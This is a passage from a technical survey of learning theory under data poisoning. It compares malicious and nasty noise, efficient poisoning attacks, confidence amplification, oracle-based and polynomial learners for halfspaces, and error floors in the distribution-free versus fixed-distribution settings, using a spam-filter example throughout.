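The method runs in polynomial time but is hardly practical. Small errors add up over the whole sample, so the proof needs very accurate estimates. For n = 1,000, p = 0.2, 20 candidates and a total loss of 0.01, the proof's parameters require more than 10¹⁶ runs of the learner per estimate. That is probably more than necessary, but the attack is still better evidence about the definition than about what real attackers can do.

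As evidence about the definition, it suggests that a polynomial time limit takes little away from an all-purpose attacker. Let f be any measure of damage between 0 and 1, with mean μ and variance ν on clean samples. The efficient attack raises its mean by

pν/(1 − p + pμ),

minus an error that can be made as small as any given 1/poly(n). For p = 0.2 and μ = 0.9 this is 0.204ν. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had shown earlier that, for some f with this mean, no p-tampering attacker can gain more than 0.211ν, even with unlimited time. At lower means the known bounds are further apart.

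The attack is efficient only if the attacker can sample from D and run L quickly. The second condition holds if L is an efficient learner. The definition fixes L before the attacker, so the attacker's running time can be a larger polynomial than L's, which allows enough time to simulate L many times. A learner that took exponential time would block this attack but would also be too slow for its owner to use.

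The attack that replaces about √n examples poses a similar problem, because the attacker has to find a nearby sample on which the learner fails. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), Mahloujifar and Mahmoody gave a polynomial-time version of this attack. If a learner fails with constant probability on clean data and the attacker can efficiently recognize failure, the attacker can raise that probability close to 1 by replacing about √n examples with correctly labeled ones.

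### Raising the confidence under nasty noise

The standard method for raising confidence trains hypotheses on separate batches and uses a holdout set to pick one. A nasty adversary can defeat this method by encoding information about the holdout set in the training batches.

Blanc and colleagues prove this with a contrived learner. Suppose either all senders are legitimate or all are spammers, and there are 100 times as many senders as examples. The learner finds the majority label in its batch. About 90 percent of the time, it gives every sender that label, which is correct. The rest of the time, it searches its batch for a special instance that encodes a list of senders. It then gives the majority label to the special instance and the senders on the list, and the opposite label to everyone else. Its average error is at most 0.1, even under nasty noise.

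The adversary replaces some examples with correctly labeled copies of a special instance that lists every sender in the entire sample, including the holdout set. If the batches are reasonably large, almost all of them receive a copy. The bad hypotheses now make no mistakes on the holdout set, although they are wrong about at least 99 percent of senders. They tie with the good hypotheses, so the method picks a bad one about 10 percent of the time, even with more batches or a larger holdout set.

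Natural learners may never behave like this, but a general theorem has to cover those that do. The repair is to drop the holdout set. The new learner shuffles the sample, splits it into t batches and trains one hypothesis on each. For every prediction, it then picks one of the t hypotheses at random. Its risk is the average of their risks, so a bad tenth contributes only about 0.1. If the original learner has average error γ under nasty noise, the new one has error at most γ + ε′, except with probability δ, for

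t = 4.5 ln(2/δ)/ε′².

For ε′ = 0.05, about 9,500 batches give 99 percent confidence, and about 26,000 reduce the failure probability to one in a million. If the original learner used 1,000 examples, the new one uses 26 million in the second case. The sample size is far larger than on clean data, where 20 batches and a holdout set suffice for a learner that succeeds half the time, but it still depends logarithmically on δ.

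The proof must handle batches whose corruptions depend on one another. After the shuffle, the clean versions of the batches are independent of one another, and so are the numbers of corruptions in them. The adversary controls only how the clean batches and the numbers of corruptions are paired. Suppose it could push the average risk above γ + ε′ with probability one in a million. With 26,000 batches, conditioning on this event would shift the distribution of the clean version of a randomly chosen batch by less than 0.02 in total variation distance, and the same holds for its number of corruptions. An adversary that faced only one batch could therefore pair data and corruptions in nearly the same way and force an average error above γ, which contradicts the assumption about the original learner.

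One drawback is that the output is a randomized hypothesis. A majority vote among the t hypotheses would be deterministic, but its risk can be up to twice their average risk. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether a deterministic hypothesis can match all the parameters they obtain for converting malicious-noise learners into nasty-noise learners.

The repair also makes Blanc and Valiant's subsampling theorem more useful. On its own, the theorem requires a sample size proportional to 1/τ⁴ to keep the added failure probability below τ, which is a factor of 10²⁴ when τ is one in a million. With the repair, subsampling only has to achieve a moderate average error, because using batches raises the confidence to the required level.

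Batches and holdout sets can also make a learner designed for clean data tolerate some corruption. Suppose the learner needs m = 1,000 examples. If the corruption rate is far below 1/m, its sample is probably clean. At a malicious noise rate of (ln m)/m, or 0.7 percent, only about one batch in 1,000 is entirely clean, but several thousand batches almost certainly include one. The learner can run on each batch, and a holdout set can then pick out a good hypothesis. Kearns and Li showed that efficient learners can tolerate malicious noise at rates of this order, provided the target error is not smaller than that. Blanc and colleagues extended the result to nasty noise. The tolerable rate still shrinks as the problem gets harder and m grows.

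### Learning with an ERM oracle

To handle a constant corruption rate, researchers often assume access to an *ERM oracle*, a subroutine that performs ERM on any dataset. A learner is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when each call counts as one step. This separates the extra computation needed to deal with an adversary from the computation needed to fit a hypothesis. Plain ERM needs only one call, so the question is what a learner can gain from a few more.

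With calls to an oracle, a learner can achieve the lower error of randomized hypotheses. Blanc's learner for malicious noise needs O(1/ε′) calls to come within ε′ of half the lowest error that deterministic hypotheses can guarantee. Under nasty noise, the same learner has an error of at most 3η/2 + ε′, compared with 2η for ERM. Blanc also found a learner with error η + ε′ when the instance distribution is known, but had no efficient way to run it, even with an oracle. Klivans and colleagues solved this problem later in 2026.

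The learner receives the poisoned sample and a second sample of clean, unlabeled instances from D. For each hypothesis c in H, it can estimate how much corruption the adversary would have needed if c were the true labeling. The estimate counts the examples that c mislabels and adds evidence that the poisoned instances differ from the clean ones. The estimate is at most about η for the true labeling. A hypothesis h is therefore good enough if, for every c, it disagrees with c no more often than c's estimate allows.

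The learner builds such an h in rounds. It keeps weights on the hypotheses in H and predicts the weighted majority label. By a lemma of Blanc's, the prediction exceeds the allowed disagreement by at most ε′ on average over these weights. The learner then shifts weight toward hypotheses with which the prediction has disagreed by more than the allowed amount, which takes one oracle call on a relabeled and reweighted dataset. The final hypothesis uses the prediction from a randomly chosen round.

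Suppose sender 7 has weight 0.2, η = 0.1, and the adversary has flipped half of sender 7's labels. Either labeling of sender 7 is consistent with the data at a corruption rate of 0.1. If the first round predicts "spammer", it disagrees with the other labeling at a rate of 0.2, which is 0.1 too much, so weight moves to that labeling until the prediction changes. Over many rounds, the predictions split about evenly, so the final hypothesis has a risk of about 0.1 whichever labeling is true, while ERM may have a risk of 0.2.

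The guarantee covers the true labeling even though the learner never finds out which one it is. The method, a form of *online optimization*, ensures that the total excess over T rounds is at most of order T^(3/4) for every c in H, beyond the ε′ that the lemma allows in each round. The average excess per round then falls like T^(−1/4), so about 1/ε′⁴ rounds suffice, ignoring constants and factors that depend on the problem. The sample size is of order

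(d log(2/ε′) + log(1/δ))/ε′⁴,

where d is the VC dimension. Blanc's inefficient learner needs only about d/ε′² labeled examples.

### Halfspaces without an oracle

For halfspaces, the oracle's task is NP-hard. Klivans and colleagues avoid the oracle by replacing the hypotheses in H with polynomials. If a polynomial of degree ℓ approximates the true labeling well under D, the learner can search over its coefficients using gradient steps instead of oracle calls. For fixed ℓ, there are about k^ℓ coefficients in dimension k.

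Using polynomials gives the adversary a new way to attack, because a few extreme instances can dominate a polynomial's average. The learner therefore filters the data in each round by looking for polynomials whose average on the poisoned sample is larger than the clean instances allow, and removing examples that cause the excess. Apart from a small initial loss, this removes at least as many corrupted examples as clean ones. Earlier algorithms filtered only once and reached an error of 2η or worse, even for a single halfspace and Gaussian data.

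The new learner reaches η + ε under three assumptions. D must be known or available through clean unlabeled instances, low-degree polynomials must approximate the hypotheses, and D must be *hypercontractive*, which means roughly that low-degree polynomials rarely take values far above their typical size. Gaussian distributions and independent random bits both qualify. The running times include:

| Hypotheses | Instance distribution | Running time |
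|---|---|---|
| One halfspace | Gaussian or uniform bits | k^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of t halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | k^Õ(log t/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform bits | k^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Monotone functions | Uniform bits | k^Õ(√k/ε) |

(Õ hides logarithmic factors.)

For halfspaces, the running time is polynomial in the dimension for each fixed ε but not in 1/ε, so it doesn't meet the standard that Blanc and colleagues use. With 100 dimensions, a polynomial of degree 4 has about 4.6 million coefficients. If the required degree were exactly 1/ε², an ε of 0.1 would require degree 100 and about 10⁵⁹ coefficients. For monotone functions, the bound isn't polynomial in the dimension even when ε is fixed.

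Klivans and colleagues argue that some assumption about D is unavoidable, because learning halfspaces under every distribution is believed to be intractable even if the adversary can corrupt only labels.

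## Every distribution or one fixed distribution

Restricting the instance distribution D makes efficient algorithms possible, but it gives up some of PAC learning's original generality. A distribution-free learner must succeed for every D, while a fixed-distribution learner may be designed for a single known D. Despite these names, D stays the same during training in both settings. Diochnos describes the D of distribution-free learning as "unknown but fixed".

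### The case for each side

A distribution-free guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data are distributed. Few designers of spam filters could write down the distribution of incoming mail, and a guarantee for Gaussian data may not hold if the data are not Gaussian. Poisoning makes a distributional assumption harder to check, because the adversary has altered the sample that the designer would use to check it.

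Some standard methods also need learners that work for many distributions. *Boosting* repeatedly runs a weak learner, which does only slightly better than guessing, on reweighted data and combines the results. Each reweighting creates a new distribution, so a weak learner that works for only one distribution can't be boosted this way.

Many problems are solvable only with assumptions about D. Halfspaces with noisy labels are one example, and convex regions of the plane are a more extreme one. Given any finite set of points on a circle, the polygon whose corners are a chosen subset contains none of the other points. Convex regions therefore shatter arbitrarily large sets, so their VC dimension is infinite, and no algorithm can learn them under every distribution, even with clean data and unlimited time. If the instances follow a Gaussian distribution, however, the algorithm of Klivans and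 colleagues learns convex regions from poisoned data with error η + ε. They note that all earlier work on efficient learning under this kind of contamination also fixed the distribution.

The choice between the two requirements also affects how much stronger one adversary is than another.

### Turning malicious-noise learners into nasty-noise learners

When running time is unlimited, malicious and nasty noise are about equally hard for classes of finite VC dimension in both settings, because ERM reaches an error of order η under either kind of noise. The comparison is less obvious for polynomial-time learners, because a class might have one that tolerates malicious noise but none that tolerates nasty noise.

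Blanc and colleagues proved that it always has one in the distribution-free setting. If an efficient learner has error ε under malicious noise at rate η, another efficient learner has error about

ε(1 − η) + η

under nasty noise at the same rate. (The exact statement multiplies this error and the failure probability δ by 1.01.)

A nasty adversary has two advantages over a malicious one: it reads the whole sample before corrupting it, and it can remove honest examples of its choice. Blanc and Valiant's subsampling theorem eliminates the first advantage, so the analysis only needs to consider an oblivious adversary that replaces D with a distribution D′ within total variation distance η. Blanc and colleagues handle removals by noting that removing probability mass from D amounts to starting from a different distribution.

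Suppose the ten email senders are equally common and η = 0.1. The adversary replaces every message from sender 7 with a falsely labeled message from sender 1. The learner's data consist of 90 percent honest messages from the other nine senders and 10 percent false ones. A malicious adversary could have produced the same data if the clean distribution had been D⁻, the uniform distribution over those nine senders. A distribution-free learner must withstand malicious noise under D⁻ too, so its hypothesis has error at most ε there. Under the real distribution D, the nine senders have total weight 0.9, and at worst the hypothesis is also wrong about sender 7, which has weight 0.1. The error under D is therefore at most 0.9ε + 0.1.

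The same argument works for any D′, because D is always a mixture of a part that the adversary leaves alone, with weight 1 − η, and a part that it may change, with weight η. If ε is η/(1 − η), the malicious-noise floor for fixed labels, the formula gives 2η, the corresponding floor for nasty noise.

The conversion is polynomial, but for a learner that uses 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, with ε = δ = 0.1, the bound on the new sample size is above 10²², ignoring constants. The conversion is useful mainly for showing which problems have efficient learners at all. For example, Rocco Servedio showed in 2003 how to boost weak learners that tolerate malicious noise at rate η into learners with error ε that tolerate a rate proportional to ηε. The conversion extends this result to nasty noise.

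### A secret key and two ways to damage it

The argument fails if the learner's guarantee covers only the uniform distribution over ten senders, because the learner then has no guarantee under D⁻. Blanc and colleagues showed that no other argument can work in its place, assuming that *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, for every constant r there is a class that an efficient learner can learn under the uniform distribution with malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient learner can learn under the same distribution with nasty noise at rate η/r.

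Each labeling in their class contains a secret *codeword*, a string of w bits from an error-correcting code. The instances are of two kinds:

- The *key side* consists of w equal blocks of instances. Every instance in the first block has the first bit of the codeword as its label, every instance in the second block has the second bit, and so on.
- On the *value side*, the labels come from a pseudorandom function whose key depends on the codeword. To an efficient algorithm without the key, they look like independent coin tosses.

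With clean data, the learner reads the codeword from the key side, computes the key and predicts every label on the value side. To prevent this, an adversary must damage the codeword.

A malicious adversary can erase a bit but cannot flip it, because it can add false labels to a block but cannot choose to remove the honest ones. Since the distribution is uniform, the learner knows roughly how many honest examples to expect in each block. If it expects 100 and sees about 100 examples with label 1 and 20 with label 0, the bit must be 1. If both labels appear about 100 times, the learner cannot determine the bit and records a question mark.

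A nasty adversary can relabel honest examples to turn a block of 1s into a block of 0s undetectably. Every codeword in the class has so few 1s that the adversary can change them all to 0s. The key side then looks the same for every codeword, and the value side looks random.

The ratio between the two rates can be as large as desired because a code can survive many more erasures than its codewords have 1s. Blanc and colleagues start from a random linear code and keep only the codewords in which at most a fraction p of the bits are 1s. The code can tolerate the erasure of almost a fraction H(p) of the bits, where

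H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

is the binary entropy. The ratio H(p)/p is at least log₂(1/p), which grows without limit as p shrinks.

After that many erasures, several codewords may fit what remains. Two codewords with so few 1s differ in at most a fraction 2p of their bits, and erasing those bits makes them indistinguishable. The decoder therefore returns a short list of candidates, and the learner picks the one whose predictions best match the data. These codewords are far from uniformly random and would make poor keys, so an *extractor* combines the codeword with a short seed to produce a nearly uniform key. The learner can try every seed.

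Suppose the key side makes up 1 percent of the instances and at most one bit in 500 is a 1. Nasty noise at a rate of 0.002 percent then keeps every efficient learner's accuracy below about 51 percent. Malicious noise at ten times that rate leaves an efficient learner with an error of about 0.1 percent. (The written proof uses a key side with half of all instances. A learner could then reach an accuracy of about 75 percent by always answering 0 on the key side, so the 51 percent that the paper states requires a smaller key side.)

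This class has no efficient distribution-free learner even for clean data, because D might never produce an instance from the key side. It therefore does not contradict the conversion theorem. The class is artificial, and the rates in the example are tiny. Blanc and colleagues leave open which natural conditions on a class would keep the gap small.

The nasty adversary in this construction changes only labels, so the gap already exists between malicious noise and adversarial label noise. Letting the adversary also change instances seems to matter less. For Gaussian data and uniform random bits, Klivans and colleagues showed that any natural class that statistical query algorithms can learn efficiently under adversarial label noise also has an efficient learner under nasty noise. The exponent in the running time may grow from order ℓ to order ℓ²/ε⁴, where ℓ is the degree of the polynomials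 that approximate the class.

### Learners that ignore contradictory examples

In the construction, the malicious-noise learner infers that the adversary has been active in any block that contains both labels in large numbers. Many other learners ignore such contradictions. Blanc and colleagues call a learner an *ICE* algorithm, for "ignore contradictory examples", if it first deletes pairs that consist of the same instance with opposite labels until none are left. ERM behaves the same way, apart from ties, because such a pair adds exactly one mistake to every hypothesis. So do algorithms that use the labels only through correlations with functions of the instance, because the two examples cancel.

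For these algorithms, the gap between the malicious and nasty noise rates that can be withstood is at most a factor of about two, even under a fixed distribution. If an efficient ICE learner withstands malicious noise at rate η, then for every constant κ below 1/2, some efficient learner withstands nasty noise at rate κη with almost the same error and confidence.

The proof shows how a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one. Suppose a nasty adversary replaces 40 honest examples with 40 false ones. A malicious adversary can insert the same 40 false examples, together with 40 copies of the honest examples with their labels reversed. The learner deletes each reversed copy along with its honest counterpart, which leaves exactly the nasty adversary's sample. The malicious adversary has used 80 corruptions instead of 40. (The number of honest examples differs slightly between the two samples,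 and the proof adjusts for this.)

ERM's error bounds are consistent with this exchange rate. With a large sample, its error is at most about 0.111 at a malicious rate of 0.1 and at most about 0.1 at a nasty rate of 0.05.

The factor of two is the best possible if one-way functions exist. In the proof, the nasty adversary relabels half of the examples in each block of the key side, so that both labels are equally common and no longer reveal the codeword. If the key side has weight 0.115, this takes a corruption rate of 0.0575. A malicious adversary with η = 0.1 leaves honest key-side examples at a rate of 0.9 × 0.115 = 0.1035, and it can add false ones at a rate of only 0.1, which is too few to balance them all. The honest labels therefore keep a small majority overall. The learner guesses each bit at random, favoring the more common label in that block, and a suitable code lets it recover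 the codeword from these guesses. Always taking the majority label could fail, because the adversary could concentrate on some blocks and narrowly outnumber the honest examples there.

Blanc and colleagues know of no natural class for which ignoring contradictions is a disadvantage. If none exists, the large separation may matter little in practice.

### Why the nasty-noise floor depends on what the learner knows

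The same choice between every distribution and one fixed distribution affects the lowest achievable error, even without time limits. Blanc proved that with randomized hypotheses, the optimal error under nasty noise is 3η/2 in the distribution-free setting and η for a fixed distribution. With fixed labels it is 2η in both. The fixed-distribution column below gives the floor for the least favorable known D, with η = 0.1:

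| Adversary and hypothesis | Every distribution | One known distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise, fixed labels | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Malicious noise, randomized hypothesis | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Nasty noise, fixed labels | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Nasty noise, randomized hypothesis | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Three of the rows stay the same because the attacks behind them make the learner confuse two labelings under the same instance distribution. Knowing that distribution does not help the learner tell the labelings apart.

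The value 3η/2 is the sum of two kinds of error, measured as fractions of the original clean sample of n examples. Blanc's learner for malicious noise makes at most ½ηn expected mistakes on the honest examples that remain, and it may also be wrong on all of the roughly ηn honest examples that a nasty adversary removed.

To show that a distribution-free learner cannot do better, Blanc constructs an attack that causes both kinds of error at once. Take 1,003 senders with any labeling possible, and η = 0.1:

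| | Weight under D | Rate in the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Sender A | 0.0992 | 0.0992 with each label |
| Sender B | 0.1 | 0.0008, always with the false label |
| Each of the other 1,001 senders | 0.0008 | 0.0008, always with the true label |

The adversary removes all of sender B's honest messages. It uses the freed share of the data to make sender A's labels uninformative and to add a few falsely labeled messages from sender B. In the poisoned data, sender B looks exactly like the 1,001 rare senders. Even if the learner knows that one of these 1,002 labels is false, it cannot tell which one, so its best choice is to trust them all. It is then wrong about sender B, which adds 0.1 to its error, and wrong about sender A half the time, which adds 0.0496. The total error is 0.1496, and it approaches 0.15 with more senders.

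Under D, a tenth of the messages should come from sender B, but fewer than one in a thousand do. A learner that knows D can detect this shortfall. It still cannot recover B's label, but it can tell which label is unreliable. If it guesses the labels of both A and B by coin toss, its error is 0.0496 + 0.05, or just under 0.1.

For general classes, Blanc's learner relies on the corruption estimates that Klivans and colleagues later built on. The estimate for a candidate labeling c is the

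largest value, over sets F, of (share of Ŝ that c mislabels or that lies in F) − (weight of F under D).

(The actual proof also allows an instance to belong to F with some probability.) Suppose c is the true labeling and F comes from a sufficiently simple family. If the sample is clean, c mislabels nothing and the share in F is close to F's weight, so the estimate is close to zero. Each corrupted example can raise the estimate by at most 1/n, so the estimate for the true labeling is at most about η.

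Counting mislabeled examples would not be enough. Suppose D is uniform over ten senders and the adversary replaces all messages from sender 7 with honest messages from the others. Either label for sender 7 then fits the data perfectly. But if F consists of the other nine senders, F makes up the whole sample while having a weight of only 0.9 under D, so the estimate is 0.1 for both labelings. A hypothesis that tosses a coin for sender 7 disagrees with each labeling by only 0.05, which the estimates allow.

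Blanc's lower bound also shows that the conversion from malicious to nasty noise cannot add less than η to the error, which answers a question Blanc and colleagues had asked. If the conversion added only η/2, for example, the optimal malicious-noise learner would become a distribution-free nasty-noise learner with error ½η + ½η = η, which is below the proven minimum of 3η/2.

### Clean unlabeled data

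The learner that reaches η does not need a formula for D. About d/ε⁴ clean, unlabeled instances are enough, up to logarithmic factors, along with about d/ε² labeled examples that may be poisoned. For ε = 0.1, the learner uses roughly a hundred times as many unlabeled instances as labeled ones. Unlabeled data are often easy to collect, since no one has to judge whether each message is spam.

Giving the learner a clean unlabeled sample from D is a middle ground between the two settings. The designer does not have to assume anything about D in advance, because the same procedure works for every D when given such a sample. In Definition 4, L would need a second input that the attack A cannot alter. Diochnos's version of distribution-specific learning, in which the learner receives the instance distribution as a hint, comes close to this. At η = 0.1, the second input lowers the optimal error from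 0.15 to 0.10, but it does not remove the computational obstacles for classes such as halfspaces.

If the adversary can change only labels, the instances in the training data give the learner a clean unlabeled sample. Blanc showed that randomized hypotheses can then reach an error of η + ε under every distribution. With an ERM oracle, the learner is also efficient and makes on the order of 1/ε² calls. The additional η/2 under nasty noise therefore arises because the learner does not know which instances the adversary removed or added.

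Blanc stresses that the unlabeled data must be trustworthy. An email provider might use its own log of incoming messages as the clean sample and take labels from user reports. An attacker who tampers only with the reports cannot hide that sender B's messages are missing from the training set. If the attacker can also delete those messages from the log, the log will match the training data, and the learner will have no evidence that sender B's label is unreliable.
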